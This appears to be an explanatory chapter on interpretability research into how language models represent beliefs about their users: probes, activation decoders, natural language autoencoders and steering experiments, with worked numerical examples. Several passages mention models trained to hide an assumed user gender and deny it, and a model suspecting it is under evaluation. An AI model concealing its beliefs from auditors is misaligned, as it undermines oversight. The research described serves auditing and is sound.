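Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model distinguishes older users from younger ones. The researcher collects conversations with users of known age and labels each conversation 1 if the user is older or 0 if the user is younger. The researcher then runs the model on each conversation and saves the activations from one layer, often at the last token, by which point the model has processed the whole conversation. Each conversation is now represented by a list of numbers, *h*, and a label.

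A linear probe computes a weighted sum of these numbers, as in the earlier illness example. It then adds a constant *b* and turns the total into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*w*·*h* + *b*)</sup>)

Training means adjusting the weights *w* and the constant until the probabilities fit the labels. With invented activations of only two numbers each, a probe might arrive at *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −1:

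| The user asks about | Label | Activations | Score *w*·*h* + *b* | Probability of "older" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing a pension | Older | (2.0, 0.5) | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| A hip replacement | Older | (1.5, 1.0) | 1.0 | 0.73 |
| Exam revision | Younger | (0.5, 1.5) | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| A first job | Younger | (0.0, 1.0) | −2.0 | 0.12 |

The probe puts all four on the correct side of 0.5, but further training could still improve it. For the hip replacement, the probability is 0.27 too low. The training program multiplies that shortfall by each activation and by a small step size, say 0.1, and adds each result to the corresponding weight. The weights become (2.04, −0.97), the constant becomes −0.97, and the probability rises to 0.75. Real training repeats this over many conversations.

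The researcher then tests the probe on conversations it was not trained on, because a probe with 4,096 weights can fit a few hundred training conversations perfectly without finding a pattern that holds in other conversations. For example, if a 70-year-old asks about a video game and the activations are (0.4, 0.9), the original weights give a probability of 0.25, which is wrong.

### TalkTuner

In 2024, Chen, Wu and colleagues built TalkTuner at Harvard, a prototype that showed people readings like these while they chatted. It ran on Meta's open model Llama 2 Chat 13B. For training, the team used synthetic conversations that GPT-3.5 wrote for users of a given age, gender, education level or socioeconomic status.

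Viegas (2024), a senior researcher on the project, said in a talk that the probe distinguished lower from upper socioeconomic status with 97 per cent accuracy. The team trained probes for the other three attributes in the same way. It originally included non-binary as a gender but dropped it, partly because the generated conversations and the resulting probes confused non-binary identity with sexual orientation. The dashboard therefore could not show that the model had inferred that a user was non-binary.

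The dashboard sat beside the chat and showed a confidence level for each attribute, updated after every turn. Users could pin an attribute, for example by setting gender to male, and have the chatbot answer again. The software pinned an attribute by adding a probe's weights to the model's activations. The probes that read an attribute most accurately were not the best at changing the answers, so the team trained a separate set for control.

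Nineteen people tried the system. After six turns, the readings of their age, gender and education were right 78 per cent of the time on average, and accuracy had risen as the conversations went on. The gap between this figure and 97 per cent suggests that real people reveal less about themselves than GPT-3.5's characters do, although the two figures cover different attributes. The study also can't show whether a wrong reading came from a false belief in Llama or an error in the probe.

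Eight participants said they were surprised that the user model existed or that it was so accurate. Seven said the dashboard made the chatbot more transparent, and eleven enjoyed the dashboard and wanted to use it in future. It also let people catch the chatbot stereotyping them, for instance by giving women shorter and less detailed answers. Noticing this often reduced their trust in the chatbot. One participant pointed out that a person of low socioeconomic status might not like having to select "low" on a screen.

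### When the user changes mid-conversation

A later experiment used 600 of the TalkTuner project's age conversations to study how quickly a model's beliefs about its user change. The model, Llama-3.2-3B, was much smaller and had 28 layers. The experimenter added "I think the age of this user is" to the end of each conversation, so that the last token would carry information about age, and trained probes for four groups: child, adolescent, adult and older adult. The probes' accuracy rose towards the middle layers and stayed high in later ones, with some reaching 95 per cent.

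Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote conversations in which someone from one age group sent the first two messages and someone from another group sent the next three. In some conversations, a user announced the change. For example, a child who has been asking about dinosaurs says his mother is taking over, and she asks for activities for a six-year-old. In others, the user changed without warning. In one of these, a child asks for a story about a flying brontosaurus, and the next message asks for a memo about project deadlines.

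When the new user announced the change, the probe's reading switched almost at once. Without an announcement, the switch took between zero and two turns on average, depending on the new user's age group, and was fastest for adolescents. In one change from child to adult, the probe still read "adolescent" at the adult's second message. Each pair of age groups had only four conversations, so the differences between groups may be due to chance.

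On a shared account, activations may mostly reflect whoever typed last, while a memory store could still mix facts about everyone who has used the account. If the two disagreed, an auditor would need to know who was typing.

### The user, or the user's words?

The memo about deadlines uses adult vocabulary, so the probe may instead have been detecting the words themselves, not any conclusion the model had drawn about who wrote them. When the experimenter removed words from prompts, he or she found that the readings depended mainly on nouns associated with an age group. The probe classified the writer of "I like dinosaurs and eating candy" as a child, though an adult could have written it.

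Viegas raised the same doubt about TalkTuner, asking whether the probes had found "a world model or a word model". The socioeconomic probe predicts a wealthy user from the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" The model has to represent the car's name to process the sentence, and a probe could learn to associate that name with wealth even if the model never inferred that the user is wealthy. An auditor could test for this with sentences that mention the car without suggesting that the user is wealthy, such as "My boss owns a Rolls-Royce and I wash it." If the probe still predicts a wealthy user, it is responding to vocabulary.

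This limit applies to probes in general. A probe is trained to predict its label, so it will use any information that helps, whether or not the model uses that information to answer.

Probes also detect only the attributes that someone chose to look for. TalkTuner could display four attributes, and Alice's health was not one of them. Adding a fifth would have required new labelled conversations and more training, and there would be no existing dataset for an inference as specific as "thinks her manager dislikes her".

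### Decoders and the LatentQA method

An auditor could use a decoder to ask what the assistant assumes about Alice's health or her manager. Most current decoders build on LatentQA, a training method from 2024.

The training data must pair activations with questions whose answers the researchers already know. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes how the original dataset does this using hidden instructions. For example, the researchers instruct an assistant to talk like a pirate and record activations from the conversation that follows. They can then ask what tone the assistant is using, since they know the correct answer from the instruction.

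The decoder usually starts as a copy of the model under study. Its prompt begins with placeholder tokens, one for each recorded list of numbers, followed by the question in plain text. While the decoder processes the placeholders, the software inserts the recorded activations in their positions. The decoder then reads the question as usual and writes an answer. If *h* stands for the activations, *q* for the question and *r* for the correct answer, training reduces

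−log *p*(*r* | *q*, *h*)

which means making the correct answer more probable. Only a small set of added weights changes, so the decoder keeps its general command of language and can attempt questions that were never in its training data.

### Transluce's decoder for beliefs about users

Choi and colleagues at the research organization Transluce applied LatentQA to user models. They built a synthetic training dataset, SynthSys, covering 80 attributes, each with 3 to 20 possible values. Every example combines a system prompt (background instructions the user does not see) with a request whose answer depends on the attribute. In one example, the system prompt mentions that the user exercises a few times a month, and the user then asks how many calories to eat per day.

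The researchers discarded examples in which the model had not adopted the belief. This left 78,964 examples for Llama-3.1-8B, about a fifth of the total, and about a quarter for the 70B version. The decoder received activations from the user's request alone, so to answer a question about exercise, it had to find information about exercise in those computed while the model read a sentence about calories.

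They tested the decoder on material that was progressively less like its training data:

- **SynthSys** again, with six attributes held back from training, including gender, age group and marital status.
- **SelfDescribe**, a set of 4,000 stereotyped self-descriptions written by language models. One user cannot start the day without a bowl of kimchi jjigae, for example. The decoder has to name a gender, or choose among more than 60 countries, occupations or religions.
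- **PRISM**, the collection of real conversations behind the gender scores reported earlier.

The decoder's advantage over asking the model varied. Asking the 8B model multiple-choice questions often worked well. A decoder that had not been trained on an attribute generally did at least as well as asking the model an open question about it, except for country, occupation and religion in SelfDescribe. It did better on gender, which models may be less likely to discuss.

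On the 70B model, the decoder correctly identified the gender of PRISM participants 47 per cent of the time. Asking the model directly gave the correct answer 26 per cent of the time with an open question and 6 per cent with multiple choice. Choi and colleagues suggest that direct questions may become less reliable as models grow more capable. But the decoder's 47 per cent is no better than guessing between male and female, which gives little reason to trust it either. The direct questions scored so low that the model was probably declining to name a gender most of the time.

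Decoders generalized better than probes to new kinds of conversation. When both were trained on all SynthSys attributes, the decoder was more accurate on the other datasets. On PRISM attributes other than gender, it was also more accurate than probes trained on PRISM itself. However, the decoder had one advantage, since it received activations from a whole message and the probes received only those from the last five tokens.

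The choice of training labels also mattered. Researchers usually train probes on the truth about each user, which rewards a probe for being right about the user even where the model is wrong. Those are the cases that a user checking for mistakes most wants to see. On PRISM, a probe trained on people's actual gender predicted Llama's beliefs less well than the decoder did.

### Testing the decoder by changing the activations

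The decoder could still predict well from information that Llama doesn't use. Choi and colleagues therefore altered the activations until the decoder changed its answer, for instance from Switzerland to Lebanon, and checked whether Llama's replies changed too.

The result depended on how the researchers built the decoder. A version that read a single middle layer and one that read every layer were about equally good at naming attributes. When the researchers edited activations through the all-layer version, Llama's replies usually changed to match the new value. When they used the single-layer version, the decoder's answer changed but Llama's replies changed much less, so someone looking only at the decoder would have concluded that the correction had worked.

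In a second test, the researchers chose which neurons (individual computing units) to edit without using the decoder. A separate method for tracing which parts of a network produce an answer identified 14 neurons that pushed Llama towards treating a user as French, 26 towards Indian and 8 towards South Korean. As the researchers strengthened the French neurons, Llama's replies shifted towards France, and this time the answers from both versions of the decoder did too. Neither version had been trained on edits of this kind, so this is stronger evidence that the decoder reads something Llama uses. The test covered only three countries in one fairly small model.

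### Tracing an answer back to concepts

A decoder gives no evidence for its answer. If the answer is that the assistant believes Alice is ill, she can't tell which part of the activations led to it. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, tried to make such answers traceable by limiting the information that passes from the activations to the decoder.

The channel is an encoder with a dictionary of 32,768 concepts, each represented by a direction in activation space. For every token, the encoder scores all the concepts, keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. For example, if there were four concepts and the encoder kept two, scores of (3.1, 0.2, 2.4, 0.9) would become (3.1, 0, 2.4, 0). The decoder receives only the resulting scores. Because the encoder doesn't receive the question, it must select concepts that are useful for many questions.

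The researchers first trained the encoder and decoder together on web pages. Each training passage had three stretches of 16 tokens, and the decoder had to predict the last stretch from the concepts active in the middle one. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained the decoder on 78 of the 80 SynthSys attributes, holding back gender and age. On those two, the decoder did about as well as an ordinary LatentQA decoder once it had been trained on enough web text. So narrowing the channel did little to hurt performance on beliefs about users. It hurt more in one test on harmful requests hidden in puzzles, where the decoder's success rate more than tripled when the researchers removed the channel.

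Software labels each concept based on passages that activate it strongly. In one conversation, the model had been told the user was a woman, and she asked about brain fog. The active concepts included one for discussions of gender and one for words such as "her" and "girl". In a conversation with a man, the relevant concepts were for the names Jeff and Luis. A specialist could interpret these clues, but most users would find them baffling.

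The concepts can also support a surprising answer from the decoder. When Llama refuses dangerous requests, it usually cites users' safety, but the decoder cited legal liability about half the time. A concept that the software had labelled as covering legal or formal contexts was active in 48 of 50 refusals. Huang, Choi and colleagues treat this as independent evidence. However, the label also covers full stops and references to future events, and a concept that broad might well be active on harmless requests too, which makes the evidence less persuasive.

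### How a decoder can invent an answer

Suppose a decoder reports that Alice's assistant believes she has a chronic illness. The decoder may have read that belief from the assistant's activations. It may instead have recovered the gist of her sick-leave email from them and inferred the illness itself, or guessed from the wording of the question.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the second possibility as a reason decoders are hard to evaluate. A decoder that reconstructs the text around an activation and then answers from the reconstruction can score as well as one that reads the model's conclusions. The first decoder's report would show what could be inferred from Alice's email, not necessarily what her assistant had inferred.

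One way to rule this out is to ask for facts that the text doesn't contain. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on biographies of 100 invented people, then gave them only the words "My name is" and a name. Their decoders, called activation oracles, had to report details such as the person's favourite food. The decoders were right about 14 per cent of the time for the open models, compared with 5 per cent for a model without decoder training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, they were right 35 per cent of the time. The decoders were therefore reading something beyond the prompt, but they missed much of what the models had learned, since the open models could answer more than 80 per cent of open-ended questions about these people. The same models did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions, so some of the missing knowledge may not have been in the activations that the decoders received.

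Karvonen and colleagues also tested versions of Google's Gemma-2-9B that other researchers had trained to treat every user as one particular gender and to deny knowing the user's gender. A decoder trained only on the original LatentQA data identified the gender correctly 91 per cent of the time with its best training setting and 65 per cent with the next best. This is encouraging for auditing models that do not disclose their assumptions, but these models had acquired the assumption through training. A belief formed from one remark in one chat probably produces a weaker signal.

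It is harder to rule out that the decoder is guessing. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a decoder built from the same base model as its subject shares that model's prior assumptions. If Llama tends to assume that people who ask technical questions are men, a decoder built from Llama probably will too. It could then match Llama's belief without reading it from the activations, and a test against Llama's own replies would count the guess as a success. A useful control would be to give the decoder activations from someone else's conversation and measure how often its answer still matches Llama's belief about the original user.

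A decoder's wrong answer may carry no sign that it is wrong. Karvonen and colleagues report that their decoders often guess wrong, and that they answer even when their confidence is low because they weren't trained to express doubt. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic in which simple rewordings of a question raised or lowered decoders' scores by up to ten points. One decoder, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, invented an explanation about memorable brand names.

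Decoders can also miss information that is present in the activations. The title of *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) refers to "concept-specific blind spots" in fine-tuned oracles. If a decoder had such a blind spot for religion, its failure to find a belief about a user's religion would be very weak evidence that the model held no such belief.

### Writing out the text before answering

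*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He et al., 2026) splits decoding into two steps. One model turns an activation back into text without being given a question. A second model then answers questions from that text alone, so a person can read the text and check whether it supports the answer.

They tested this on passages of up to 64 tokens, asking one question about the gist of each and one about a detail. For Llama-3.1-8B, activation oracles scored 0.42 out of 1, a LatentQA decoder 0.48, and the best two-stage system 0.62. On clinical summaries, that system also invented patients' names far less often than the question-answering decoders did. However, more than a third of its reconstructions were highly repetitive.

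The method has a more basic drawback for auditing a user model, because its first stage learns to reproduce what the model read. A perfect reconstruction of Alice's email would contain her request for sick leave but not the model's conclusion that she is chronically ill, unless that conclusion also appeared in the text. The second model might then infer an illness by itself, which would bring back the original problem, although the auditor could see it happening.

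*Building Better Activation Oracles* recommends using better conversational training data and feeding in activations from several layers and tokens at once. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) uses a shared decoder for several models, so auditors would not have to train a new one for each model. The decoder transfers well for general meaning but less well for precise facts, so it might detect that a model thinks someone is unwell but not identify the disease.

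### Descriptions without a question

The natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic published in May 2026, does not need a question as input. It has two parts, each starting from a copy of the model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor uses only those paragraphs to predict the original activation. Training rewards both parts when the reconstruction is close to the original.

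If an activation is (0.6, 0.8) and its reconstruction is (0.5, 0.7), the squared error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If the autoencoder's mean error is also 0.02, and always answering with the average activation would give a mean error of 0.10, the autoencoder explains 1 − 0.02/0.10, or 80 per cent, of the variation. Anthropic's systems explained between 60 and 80 per cent on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The score applies to the description as a whole, so a description can score well and still contain false statements.

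Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that an unprompted description of a model's activations is better evidence than an answer to a specific question, because asking whether the model thinks the user is Russian suggests an answer. Their best example comes from early training versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation that ended with a reply in Russian, the descriptions showed, long before the reply, that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. These signs appeared before the user mentioned vodka, and when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian.

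They found the same pattern in four more conversations, involving Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the descriptions kept mentioning the language that the model eventually used and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. This led the researchers to suspect that someone had translated the prompts of some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. Few readings of a model's belief about its user have been confirmed so concretely, and the user could hardly have guessed that the model held this belief.

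The descriptions also contain many errors. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked claims against the source text, general themes were right more often than names or quotations, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also made the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one did, but the effect was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

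All these checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can look up. To check claims about the model's beliefs, the researchers had to change the situation and see whether the readings changed too. For the belief that a conversation is a test, they rewrote test questions to resemble ordinary messages, and the descriptions then mentioned testing less often or no more often than before. An auditor could check beliefs about users in a similar way, by removing the clues to someone's gender one at a time and seeing whether the readings weaken.

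### Long conversations and stored memories

Opus 4.6 is far larger than the Llama models in most of this research, so size alone does not prevent researchers from reading a model's activations. The computation required is a bigger obstacle. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to run it on every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

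Sampling activations at a few tokens can miss a lot. In one test, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being evaluated. Descriptions of the activations at 50 randomly chosen tokens per reply detected this suspicion less often than reading the replies did, and even tokens right next to the remark did not reveal it. A belief about Alice's health might likewise be visible at only a few points in a long chat.

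None of these experiments tested an assistant that carries memories from one conversation to the next. SynthSys comes closest, because a sentence in a system prompt about how often someone exercises resembles a stored memory added to the context. A real memory store would supply dozens of such sentences, some wrong or out of date, and the model might use one and ignore the others. If a decoder's output mentioned Alice's illness, it could be repeating an entry from the context. To find out whether the model had also inferred the illness from her messages, an auditor would have to delete the entry, rerun the conversation and decode the activations again.

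## How can one tell whether a belief drives the answers?

Suppose a decoder correctly detects that Alice's assistant believes she is chronically ill. That belief may still not affect which hotels the assistant recommends. To find out, a researcher has to change the belief, keep Alice's request the same, and compare the recommendations.

### Information that a model does not use

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT, an early language model, used the information that probes could read from it. They removed a grammatical property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, from the model's activations and checked whether BERT became worse at predicting words. How well a probe could read a property did not correlate with how much removing it worsened BERT's predictions.

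Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that tells true statements from false ones in Google's Gemma-2-9B. They broke the model's activations into 16,384 features and ranked these twice, by how closely the probe's weights matched them and by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about 12 per cent of the top features in one ranking were also at the top of the other. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the model's answer for 13 per cent of statements, and removing 54 flipped 27 per cent. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6 per cent, and removing random features flipped 1 per cent. The experiment was about truth, not users, but a probe for a user's illness could also rely on features that have little effect on the model's answers.

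### Changing the belief and nothing else

Steering means changing a model's activations in a chosen direction to see how its answers change. To steer a belief about health, a researcher might average the activations from conversations with people the model takes to be healthy, then subtract the average for people it takes to be ill. The difference is a direction, *d*. While the model processes Alice's request for hotels, the software adds this direction to the activations *h* at one layer, multiplied by a strength α:

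*h*′ = *h* + α*d*

The model then finishes its computation and writes an answer. If the researcher also turns off the randomness in how the model picks words, any difference in the hotels must come from the change.

A big enough change in any direction can disturb an answer, so the researcher also tries changes of the same size in random directions. If the original change is (0.6, −0.8), its length is √(0.6² + 0.8²) = 1, and (0.8, 0.6) would be a fair control because its length is also 1. If such controls change the hotels just as often, the experiment provides no evidence about illness. The researcher should also check that the answers still make sense and that the model's other beliefs about Alice, such as her age, haven't changed.

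Steering the model to believe that a healthy user is ill shows that such a belief can affect its recommendations. To show that the belief shaped Alice's list, the researcher has to remove it from the model during her conversation.

Even a well-controlled experiment can mislead, because an intervention can work by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use, as Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* For example, suppose a model's activations consist of two numbers. The first is 2 for rich users and 0 for poor ones, but nothing later in the network uses it. Raising the second would make the model recommend more expensive hotels, but it is 0 for everyone. A researcher looking for a direction that changes the recommendations might find one that combines the two numbers equally. Copying a rich user's value along that direction into a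 poor user's activations turns (0, 0) into (1, 1). This raises the second number, so the model recommends more expensive hotels, even though wealth never affected its recommendations in ordinary conversations.

### Belief Self-Distillation

Distillation usually means training one model to reproduce another's answers. In Belief Self-Distillation, which Holmov and colleagues published in September 2026, the two models are copies of the same model. The aim is to compress the model's beliefs about a user into a short list of numbers that researchers can read and change.

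The researchers first put each of the multiple-choice questions described earlier to the model in at least four layouts, varying the wording and the positions of the options. They then average the model's probabilities over the layouts to get the belief distribution, *b*, for each conversation and attribute.

One copy of the model, the teacher, then reads the conversation. The other copy, the student, sees only a question about the user, such as what their income is. A learned table of weights called the read map, *A*, compresses the teacher's activations at the last token into a user vector of 128 numbers:

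*v* = *A* *h*<sub>teacher</sub>

A second table, the write map *B*, expands the vector to the size of the student's activations, and the software adds the result to them:

*h*′<sub>student</sub> = *h*<sub>student</sub> + *B* *v*

The student now answers the question without access to the conversation, so anything specific to this user in its answer must have come through the 128 numbers.

Training adjusts *A* and *B* to bring the student's probabilities, *b̂*, close to the belief distribution. The measure of the gap between them is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which sums over the possible answers *i*:

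*D*(*b* ‖ *b̂*) = Σ *b*<sub>*i*</sub> log(*b*<sub>*i*</sub> / *b̂*<sub>*i*</sub>)

In the earlier example, the model assigns 0.2 to low income, 0.7 to middle and 0.1 to high. If the student assigns one third to each, the divergence is about 0.30. If it assigns 0.25, 0.65 and 0.10, the divergence falls to about 0.007, and a perfect match would bring it to zero. Training minimizes the average divergence over all conversations and attributes without changing the language model.

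The researchers used about 58,000 conversations, of which roughly 27,000 were real chats from WildChat and 31,000 were adversarial prompts from WildJailbreak. They set aside about 7,000 of the total for testing. They trained separate maps for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B.

Five of the 13 attributes are social: gender, continent, education, income and political orientation. The rest describe how the person thinks and behaves, and include emotional state, intent, trust in AI and preferred kind of evidence. Neither this list nor TalkTuner's includes health.

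### How often steering changed the beliefs

Holmov and colleagues changed the model's belief about a user, for instance from male to female, by subtracting the average user vector for "male" conversations from the average for "female" ones and adding the difference to the model's activations through the write map. They tested 86 such changes on 50 conversations each and counted how often the model's multiple-choice answers flipped. For comparison, they also steered the model with differences between full activations, the usual method, and with random directions of the same size.

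| Model | Through the user vector | Ordinary steering | Random direction | Changes for which the learned write map beat a random one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% | 21% | 13% | 85 of 86 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 38% | 27% | 62 of 86 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 44% | 21% | 15% | 71 of 86 |

The Llama result is the most impressive. Random changes flipped more than a quarter of Qwen's answers, so the control is necessary. Success also varied by attribute. Steering changed beliefs about trust in AI at least 86 per cent of the time on every model, but on Qwen it changed beliefs about the user's continent only 18 per cent of the time.

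Steering was also imprecise. When the researchers changed one belief in Llama, the answers about the other 12 attributes flipped 37 per cent of the time on average, more often than ordinary steering changed the attribute it was aimed at. Some of these flips may reflect associations the model has learned, such as between income and education. But if an auditor lowers the model's estimate of a user's income and the model then suggests cheaper trips, a different belief may be responsible.

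These percentages all describe answers to questions about the user. For ordinary tasks, the researchers give examples, such as a story whose main character changes gender, a different film recommendation and the cheaper travel advice mentioned earlier, but they do not report how often steering changes such answers. Outside the questions about the user, they systematically measured only refusal, which inferred intent does affect.

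### Does the method inherit errors from the questions?

Belief Self-Distillation learns from a model's answers to questions about the user, so it has the same problems as asking the model directly. In particular, the question itself may create a belief the model did not already hold. The method is meant to recover whatever the model believes, so a false belief in the user vector is not a failure.

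The answers could easily reflect the way a question is asked, or a model's default answer, rather than a belief about the user. The gender question, for instance, has no "cannot tell" option. Llama chose "university" as the education level in 94 per cent of conversations, which looks more like a default than an inference about each person. When the researchers reworded the questions and rotated the options, 72 to 78 per cent of the answers, depending on the model, matched the most common answer for that conversation and attribute. Averaging across these versions therefore helps, but the wording still has a noticeable effect.

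Another difficulty is that the researchers trained the write map on the same kind of question they used to score it. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) studied methods that learn which part of an activation to copy from one run of a model into another. Copying the learned part often changes the output more than copying the whole activation does. For film reviews in one small model, copying a single learned direction moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole activation. They traced most of the excess to training that rewards a bigger effect. When they instead trained the method to match the effect of the whole input, most of the excess disappeared.

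Belief Self-Distillation is less exposed to this problem than some methods, because it is trained to match a given set of probabilities rather than to produce the largest possible change. But for each type of steering, the researchers reported the strength that flipped the most answers while still leaving them usable. On Llama, they tried changes up to 1.9 times the size of an average activation, which may take the model well outside its normal operation. The gap between 78 and 21 per cent is therefore good evidence that the learned map can change these answers, but weaker evidence that it does so through the same mechanism as the model's own beliefs.

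A more convincing test would use tasks outside the training. For example, a researcher could steer the model's belief about the user's income in several hundred travel requests and record the prices of the hotels it recommends. Transluce came closer to this when it tested its decoder by checking whether the model's replies to everyday requests changed.

### The default user

The user vectors for different conversations are surprisingly similar. Their average cosine similarity is between 0.89 and 0.92 depending on the model, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. Holmov and colleagues call the average vector the default user. In all three models, the probes classify this user as male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and well-intentioned, but only the last with high confidence (0.98).

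The default user here is an average over a particular set of conversations, more than half of them adversarial prompts. The American default that Choi and colleagues found is what a model assumes without any description of the user, so the two are not directly comparable. An auditor who reports a model's default user should therefore say how they measured it.

The three models also organize their beliefs about users in partly similar ways. Two models can represent conversations with entirely different numbers and still place the same conversations close together or far apart. The researchers compared these arrangements using centred kernel alignment, a score that is 1 when the arrangements are identical. It averaged 0.75 between pairs of models, against 0.01 when the researchers shuffled the conversations.

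One model's user vectors can be rotated to line up with another's. In a test on conversations about which the two models held different beliefs, the second model's probe read the first model's belief from the rotated vector 53 to 54 per cent of the time, compared with 30 per cent for a random rotation. An auditing tool built for one model might therefore be adaptable to another. But because the test used a probe, it shows that the beliefs are readable across models, not that they would change the second model's answers.

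### Probes trained on artificial cues

Real conversations rarely have reliable labels, so researchers have often trained probes on text in which the user's characteristics are obvious. Holmov and colleagues created 15,000 short prompts to test how well such probes work in real use. Each prompt began with a statement such as "I don't have much money", followed by an unrelated task, such as explaining why people must file tax returns.

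Probes trained on the artificial prompts had macro-F1 scores of 0.98 or 0.99 on similar prompts but 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations, not far above the 0.34 expected by chance. (Macro-F1 gives rare answers the same weight as common ones.) Probes trained on natural conversations scored 0.70 to 0.72 on other natural conversations and 0.58 to 0.72 on the artificial prompts.

A probe could have earned a near-perfect score by recognizing sentences from training, because the test prompts contained new tasks but described each characteristic in the same four phrasings. The comparison on natural conversations also somewhat favours the other probes, because it treats the model's multiple-choice answers as correct, and only those probes were trained on such answers. The drop from the near-perfect scores therefore reflects both unfamiliar text and a different definition of the correct answer.

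A high score on artificial text is poor evidence that a probe can read beliefs from ordinary chats. This concern applies to TalkTuner, which was trained on synthetic conversations, although its accuracy with real people held up much better than the concern would suggest. Earlier studies have shown that models represent what users announce about themselves or what stereotyped characters say. Researchers would need to repeat these studies on natural conversations to find out how much models infer about a user from an ordinary request, such as one for help with a spreadsheet.

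However, explicit cues can also occur in real use when an assistant has memory. If the system adds "User has a low income" to the context, the model reads a statement much like those in the 15,000 prompts. A probe trained on such statements might be good at detecting that the model has read a stored memory but miss what the model has inferred from the conversation.

The choice of cue also affects studies of models' answers. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on writing and advice tasks. They indicated a user's age, gender or race in six ways, including names, explicit statements and past conversations. The answers were broadly similar across cues, but the differences between groups depended on the cue, and very explicit cues produced more bias. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization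 and Bias* (2026) also compares names, chat histories and explicit labels, which it presents as memory entries, and adds dialect.

### When stereotypes outweigh what users say

The artificial cues do have the advantage of letting researchers control exactly what a user has revealed. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, used this control to separate what users say about themselves from what their interests suggest. They built 14,000 conversations from templates. In each, a simulated user introduced themselves, with or without stating their age, gender, race or socioeconomic status. The user then asked for advice about six foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits, which were either neutral or stereotypically associated with a group.

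Researchers trained probes on the introductions and applied them to the rest of the conversation. When a user who had not stated their race mentioned stereotypically Asian interests, such as miso soup, the probe on Gemma 2 9B classified the user as Asian 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 7.4 per cent after neutral conversations. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rates were 24.6 per cent and zero. Yet when the user asked what their race or gender was, none of the three models named the stereotyped group in more than 2 per cent of its answers.

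Indirect requests revealed more. When asked for a story about a festival "from my culture" after a conversation about stereotypically Asian interests, Llama wrote one with Korean street food and K-pop. These probes were trained on explicit introductions, so their readings of later turns are open to the doubts described above, but the story shows that the model's output changed.

Stereotypes can also conflict with what a user has said. For example, if a man states his gender and then asks about clothing design, a model may start treating him as a woman. Llama's probe indicated the wrong gender in up to 38.6 per cent of such conversations. In Gemma's answers to indirect questions, mentions of the stereotyped gender rose by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points.

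Neplenbroek and colleagues then used the probes' weights to steer the models back towards the identity the user had stated. The stated group became the most probable one in more than 77 per cent of conversations, and the models also mentioned it more often in their answers. Steering too strongly reduced the answers to little more than the name of the group.

Steering the models towards "no information" mostly failed when the user had not stated an identity. It also made them mention the stereotyped group more often in their answers to indirect questions. So it may be easier to replace a wrong belief with a correct one than to stop a model from assuming anything, which is a problem for users who would rather not give their race or gender.

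### Removing the effect of a cue

Film recommendations are a more practical test, because the user isn't asking the assistant to describe them. Yan, Wu and Le (2026) compared pairs of conversations that followed the same outline in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*. In each pair, one conversation contained hints of the user's race, gender or age, such as a mention of the African American holiday Kwanzaa, and the other contained neutral remarks. Both ended with a request for five films.

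The researchers tested nine kinds of hint on five models, with 50 pairs each. Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the film recommendations on all five models, while hints that the user was white changed them on none. The researchers then measured how far the activations differed within each pair, relative to the size of the activations for the film request alone. In the clearest case, this difference correlated at 0.87 with the change in recommendations. The correlation was much weaker where the recommendations hardly changed.

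To test whether the difference in activations caused the change, they also removed it. They averaged the differences for each kind of hint to get a direction, then removed the part of the activation along that direction. For example, if the activation is (3, 4) and the direction is (1, 0), full removal leaves (0, 4).

On Qwen3-8B, removing the direction for race reduced the share of recommended films associated with the hinted race by up to 12.8 percentage points. Removing a random direction of the same size had almost no effect. Telling the model to ignore demographics was usually less effective, and on Mistral-7B it sometimes made recommendations more stereotyped. The models lost at most 2.8 points on a general knowledge test.

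However, the largest effects came at five times the strength of full removal. In the example above, that would turn (3, 4) into (−12, 4), which reverses the original signal and makes it four times as large. The result shows that the direction can control the recommendations, but it overstates how much of the original change came from that direction.

The intervention could seldom remove a belief about one characteristic without affecting another. When conversations contained hints of two characteristics, models recommended films associated with the targeted one significantly less often in 7 of 18 settings, and recommendations associated with the other stayed the same in only 3 of those. The intervention worked best on Mistral, where recommendations of films associated with gender fell by 16.9 points and those associated with race barely changed. On Qwen3-8B, removing the belief about race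 also removed much of the effect of age. Yan and colleagues add that removing a belief about age could be harmful if it leads the model to recommend unsuitable films to a child.

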